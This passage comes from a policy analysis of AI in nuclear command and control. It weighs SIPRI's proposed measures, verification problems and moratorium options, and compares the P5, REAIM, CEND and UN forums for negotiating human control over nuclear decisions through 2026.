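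Because states are unlikely to give up whole classes of technology, Su and colleagues also propose rules of conduct modelled on the 1972 Soviet–US agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Such rules could keep drones at a safe distance from submarines and warships. As examples of provocation, Su and colleagues cite an Australian, British and US test of AI that analyses sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that photographed a US naval base. The rules would do less about these activities, because a captain can see a drone coming too close but cannot see what software does with recorded data.

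They also recommend hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. A hotline could help the owner of a lost drone explain what had happened. It would help little in the 30–45 seconds that Pakistan reportedly had to assess an Indian missile in 2025, so it would be useful mainly before an attack or after the first strike. Finally, each nuclear-armed state could declare how it intends to use AI in its nuclear forces, and the UN Security Council could endorse a joint declaration.

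### The two-tier scheme

The March 2025 paper proposes organising these measures in two tiers. In the upper tier, all nuclear-armed states would accept general principles, starting with human control over nuclear decisions. The lower tier would contain system-specific measures, which states could revise as the technology changes. Nuclear-armed states would first identify the systems where advanced AI worries them most, then agree on technical red lines for those parts of NC3 or for delivery systems. Coordinated national rules would cover other military systems that affect nuclear weapons, such as missile defences and underwater or space surveillance.

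SIPRI compares this two-tier approach with a proposal for autonomous weapons that would prohibit some types and regulate the rest. States would not need to agree on a definition of AI, which they have failed to do, or negotiate a new treaty whenever a new type of model appears. But nearly all the protection would come from the lower tier, where states would have to discuss their most secret systems. An agreement on the upper tier alone would add little to the promise they have already made.

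### Verification and the temptation to seek advantage

Limits on AI are hard to verify. Inspectors would have to examine the code to confirm that a command system had no automatic launch mode, and Boulanin and colleagues doubt that any nuclear-armed state would allow it. SIPRI's 2025 paper calls the necessary access "practically impossible", even between cooperating states. Inspectors who got access still could not tell from the code how readily an officer defers to the system.

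Boulanin and colleagues suggest that states could ban full automation without verification, as they did for biological weapons in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. That precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. An unverified ban could still help officers and officials who oppose automation argue their case within their own governments, but it would give rivals little reassurance.

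Verification is a smaller problem for measures that a state has its own reasons to carry out. No government wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so testing, training and independent sensors are worthwhile even if rivals do nothing. Exercise announcements and hotline use are easy to observe. Verification matters most for promises to give up something useful, such as faster warning or better tracking of submarines.

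These are also the promises that states have the strongest incentive to avoid. Su and colleagues acknowledge that some of states' reluctance to accept limits may come from the hope of strategic advantage. In January 2026, the US Defense Department adopted an "AI-first" strategy that presents military adoption of AI as a race. A weaker state may also resist transparency, because an enemy that knows how its warning system works could fool it more easily.

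### Stricter alternatives

A moratorium on high-risk models in NC3 would go further than the promise of human control. States would keep such models out for a fixed period, or until they had reliable tests, regardless of the role of human operators. Automation bias could not undermine that commitment, because operators would have no high-risk model to trust. States might also accept a temporary halt more readily than a permanent ban. The moratorium closely resembles the 2020 advice on command and control, but it would be a shared commitment and could extend to early warning and advice to leaders.

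States would first have to agree on what counts as high-risk. Saltini proposes thresholds based on the model's characteristics, its role in or near NC3, and the human control and backup systems around it. Her guiding principle is that no AI failure may cause a miscalculation or raise the risk of catastrophe. Few machine-learning systems for early warning could meet that standard today, so strict thresholds might have much the same effect as a moratorium. They would be more precise than a moratorium but would require states to share more information about their systems.

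The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sets out another approach, based on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. Participants noted that some parts of NC3 already use AI and that the risks vary greatly with its function. The options from the meeting would deny AI any authority to launch nuclear weapons but allow lower-risk uses such as maintenance. Evaluators would test operators and the AI together under realistic conditions, the most direct way to find out whether the operators can catch the AI's mistakes.

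The Federation of American Scientists also wants barriers against "function creep", in which a tool introduced for a harmless task gradually gains a role in decisions. Each move to a more sensitive task would require new review, testing and authorisation. This would be a valuable addition to SIPRI's measures, because a state could otherwise reach a dangerous degree of automation through small changes without ever deciding to.

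A moratorium would have the same verification problem as the limits SIPRI proposes, and states that fear a surprise attack would have the same reasons to refuse it. The case for a moratorium is strongest for models that advise leaders on whether to use nuclear weapons. Their benefits are uncertain, automation bias could make their mistakes hard to catch, and a state could decide on its own not to use them without weakening its ability to detect an attack or retaliate.

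## Where states should negotiate, and the place of the P5

States can test systems and train staff on their own, but declarations, hotlines and shared limits require agreement with other states, so states need a forum to negotiate them. Su and colleagues would start outside the P5, although its members own nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons and already meet to discuss them.

### How the P5 process works

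The P5 process is a series of informal consultations that began in 2009 under British leadership. The five states take turns as chair. They send nuclear policy officials, who are sometimes deputy ministers or technical experts but never heads of state, according to *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for arms control. Much of the discussion concerns doctrine, to make the states less likely to misread one another. The five also have a shared glossary of nuclear terms.

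The P5 have achieved little on AI. The United States raised the use of AI in nuclear command with the other four and tried to negotiate a shared commitment to human control, but Russia was reportedly reluctant. SIPRI's March 2025 paper bases both points on a single US statement from July 2024, so this is only the US account. The five have never issued a joint declaration on the subject, although Su and colleagues believe they broadly accept human control as an "implicit norm".

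SIPRI also says that progress stalled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Results did stall, but the P5 kept meeting. Russia chaired a session in Geneva in 2024, and China convened one in Dubai that December. *P5 Conferences* (2026), a collection of official texts, describes the Dubai session as a "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines". The United Kingdom then chaired two more sessions.

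The process was already producing little before the invasion. It issued regular joint positions only until 2016, according to the *Editorial Preface* (2026) to the same collection. The last joint statement came in January 2022, when the five affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The war in Ukraine therefore only partly explains the lack of results, and ending it might not revive the process.

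France now chairs the P5. In April 2026 its foreign minister said the five would be urged to discuss strategic risks, a halt to producing fissile material, the nuclear test ban treaty and strategic stability. AI could come under strategic risks, but it is not on the minister's list as the Arms Control Association quotes it. Officials from the five states met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026 without announcing the meeting, and none of the governments has described what they discussed.

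### Why SIPRI would start elsewhere

SIPRI's main objection to the P5 format is that it excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. This limits what the five can agree on even among themselves, because they may fear a disadvantage if they accept rules that do not bind the other four.

The objection is much stronger against technical limits than against a joint declaration. China would lose nothing to India by promising that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it might lose something if it limited AI in its early-warning system and India did not.

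In the short term, Su and colleagues see most promise in bilateral and multilateral talks on reducing risk, which have already produced some ideas on crisis communication and notification. They suggest that states could develop these ideas in two existing forums, the REAIM summits on responsible military AI and CEND (Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament). CEND is an informal US-launched initiative that brings together officials from more than 40 states, including some nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. These forums could be "stepping stones" to talks among the P5 or eventually to a UN body. In the meantime, Su and colleagues would keep asking the P5 to confirm human control explicitly.

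SIPRI's view of the right forum has changed. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues judged that the only suitable UN forum was the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In March 2025, SIPRI thought a standalone platform for AI and nuclear weapons could "ultimately" be valuable. That October, Su and colleagues called a dedicated forum "not realistic", citing mistrust between states and differences in their technological capabilities.

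The two 2025 positions are compatible if the first describes a distant goal and the second describes present conditions. But three of the October report's four authors also wrote the March paper, and they do not explain the change of emphasis, even though mistrust and unequal technology already existed in March.

REAIM also does little to fill the gaps in the P5. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action from its 2024 summit in Seoul, but only four have nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Compared with the P5, that group adds Pakistan but lacks China and Russia. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text. Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that India has endorsed neither of the first two REAIM declarations.

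### What states have promised, and where

States have promised human control in several forums since 2022, in different wordings. The statements below come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Date | Where | Nuclear-armed states behind it | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Working paper for the NPT conference | France, UK, US | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
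| February 2023 | Draft of a US-led declaration on military AI | US | The same, but the November version omits it |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | France, Pakistan, UK, US | The same |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting | China, US | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | China | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| February 2026 | Statement in Geneva | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
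| 2026 | National report to the NPT conference | Russia | Human judgement to "play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | National report to the NPT conference | US | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

All of the P5 have now endorsed some version of the principle. The Russian and Indian statements are the most important additions, because in October 2025 SIPRI had found no clear official position from either government. SIPRI had also noted concerns that the second Trump administration might abandon some of its predecessor's policies on responsible AI, but the US report keeps almost the same wording on nuclear decisions.

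China's position has become vaguer. Saalman notes that its 2025 white paper returned to the general language of 2021 and did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. China has not built on what Xi said in 2024, though it has not withdrawn it.

The history of the wording also counts against the idea of stepping stones. Three members of the P5 wrote it in 2022 and REAIM adopted it two years later, so the language spread from nuclear-armed states to the wider forum. China then accepted a narrower version in a bilateral meeting, two months after declining to endorse REAIM's. Discussion at REAIM may have helped bring about that acceptance, but there is little sign of this in the public record.

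A joint P5 text would probably have to use the narrow version, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the final step. In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it said, international law does not clearly define them. The narrow version might avoid that objection. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

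### REAIM, the UN and the NPT since October 2025

The third REAIM summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026 and took place in A Coruña, Spain. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, argues in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that REAIM has done important work but lacks the support of the United States, Russia and China, the three states with the largest nuclear arsenals. He adds that its agenda is too broad to deal properly with nuclear operations.

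The General Assembly acted sooner than SIPRI's sequence implied. On 1 December 2025, it adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution urges nuclear weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will remain under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously. Neither REAIM nor the P5 had produced a text devoted to the subject. But the resolution is not binding, and the policies it urges resemble the national declarations that Su and colleagues had proposed.

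A broader resolution on military AI, 80/58, shows how much cooperation the UN can expect. It did little more than arrange three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, due in June 2026, which Kimball called inconclusive. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 167 states voted for the resolution and 5 against, with 5 abstentions. The opponents were Burundi and four states with nuclear weapons, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

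SIPRI's suggestion that states submit their views has also been partly tried. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI for a 2025 report, only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 that replied to a similar request on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues take this to mean that states have less developed positions on military AI in general. A request about nuclear command might get even fewer replies, since most governments know little about such systems and those that do know keep them secret.

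The NPT Review Conference of April and May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026) writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that it was "deadlocked over a single regional issue, in this case Iran". AI did not cause the failure, but the outcome supports SIPRI's reluctance to depend on NPT meetings, where an unrelated dispute can prevent agreement on everything else.

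### The case for starting with the P5

The best argument for the P5 process is that it continued when other channels closed. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. China and the United States met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. The P5 still met in Geneva and Dubai in 2024. This makes the process useful for discussing AI in nuclear forces, a subject that matters most when relations are bad.

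The Normandy P5 Initiative, which brings together non-government experts from the five countries, has made a more specific case. *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), a summary by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and its co-organiser, says the P5 process would be the "obvious place" to discuss AI in nuclear command. It argues that a joint declaration should be achievable because the five had already made such statements individually or as a group of three. The claim about earlier statements was overstated in June 2024, but it is much closer to the truth now, after the Biden–Xi statement and Russia's 2026 report.

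The GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) describes practical steps suggested at a second roundtable in December 2024. The P5 could give the subject to their recently created expert track, add terms about AI to their glossary, and write joint guidelines against systems that might launch a pre-emptive strike on the basis of a prediction. The glossary is the most promising of these ideas because the five could use it to agree on what they mean by human control, and they have defined nuclear terms together before without having to reveal how their forces work.

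These summaries are not consensus documents, and experts who attend a P5 initiative are likely to think well of the format. Even so, the June participants said the P5 were cautious because of secrecy and competition, and because some thought the technology immature and some even denied that there were risks. They also thought that any agreement to control AI in nuclear systems would need strong direction from the five states' leaders, who do not attend the P5 process.

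The June summary also makes the declaration conditional on keeping AI separate from other disputes, which is hard to do. In the week the P5 met in New York in October 2026, a US assistant secretary of state publicly repeated the charge that China had carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020.

P5 talks could get in the way of bilateral ones. An American contributor to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* complains that China treats its part in the process as an adequate substitute for direct talks with the United States. The contributor also faults the Chinese and British chairs for lacking ambition. Kimball similarly worries that five-sided negotiations could become an excuse for doing nothing, because the states' forces differ so much in size and structure. He wants bilateral talks to start at once, whatever the five do together.

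A middle position is to use both. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends that nuclear-armed states begin with national fail-safe reviews and bilateral crisis protocols. Meanwhile, the P5 process would develop a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents, and the handling of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. The last item goes well beyond a declaration, and the absence of India and Pakistan from the P5 would start to matter there.

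### The case for a UN treaty

Many states without nuclear weapons see little reason to leave the subject to the states that have them. A nuclear war would harm non-nuclear states too, and they have no seat in the P5 process. They also have grounds to distrust the P5. Kimball says that at the 2026 NPT conference, the five methodically forced out any passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. National policies on human control are a weak substitute for law because the next government can change them.

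Some of these states also suspect that talks on "risk reduction" normalise the possession of nuclear weapons and distract from disarmament. SIPRI reports this objection, which also applies to its own plan because that plan starts with risk reduction. A treaty could address this concern by placing limits on AI within a broader commitment to disarm. The General Assembly is an attractive place to pursue such a treaty because all states have a seat there and no single state can block a decision.

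In July 2026, an assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. That phrase would need a lot of work before it could become law, since states that already use AI in these systems would presumably deny being reckless. The European Leadership Network's commentary says the treaty deserves serious consideration but would take time, and recommends pursuing confidence-building measures in parallel.

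A treaty negotiated through the UN would bind only the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and four of them voted against even informal exchanges on military AI. UN talks can also be slow. After more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, states agree on some principles but not on whether they need a new instrument.

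Kimball offers a more modest role for the UN's wider membership. Nuclear-armed states would report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they do about the risks. This would give other states some say without waiting for a treaty, although the reporting governments would decide how much to reveal. Some diplomats from states without nuclear weapons do not want to bypass the P5. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 2026 conference, said afterwards that continued engagement among the five was critical to reducing risks, according to the ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026).

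### Do recent events favour SIPRI's order?

The most notable steps in late 2026 came from the leaders of the United States and China. After they held a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

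This agreement would be broader than the Biden–Xi statement but is weaker in form. Both governments published the 2024 commitment, whereas this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, as Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*.

Also in Shenzhen, on 19 November, China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and AI is not among the points the association reports. All three governments had already endorsed human control separately, so a sentence on it should have been easy to add. France and the United Kingdom, which helped write the 2022 commitment, were not part of the meeting.

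These events support the first part of SIPRI's order. Su and colleagues expected talks on risk in smaller formats to be the most promising, and governments have made new commitments to talk in those formats. The P5 process met in the same period but produced no public results. The evidence is still thin, because announcing a dialogue is much easier than sustaining one, and China has broken off such talks before.

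The case for REAIM as a stepping stone looks weaker than it did in October 2025. REAIM has little support from the powers whose agreement matters most, and they have started talking without it. The case for giving CEND a place in the sequence is stronger, because it includes nuclear-armed states that the P5 process and the new three-way dialogue both leave out. But CEND depends on US interest, and there is no public sign that it has changed any government's position on AI.

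A joint P5 declaration on human control no longer needs this preparation. France, as chair, could propose one using the narrow wording that China and the United States accepted in 2024. It would add only a little to what the five have said separately, but it would give them an agreed text to refer to when they discuss what human control covers. Limits on particular systems, however, are better suited to talks between the rivals concerned, such as India and Pakistan.
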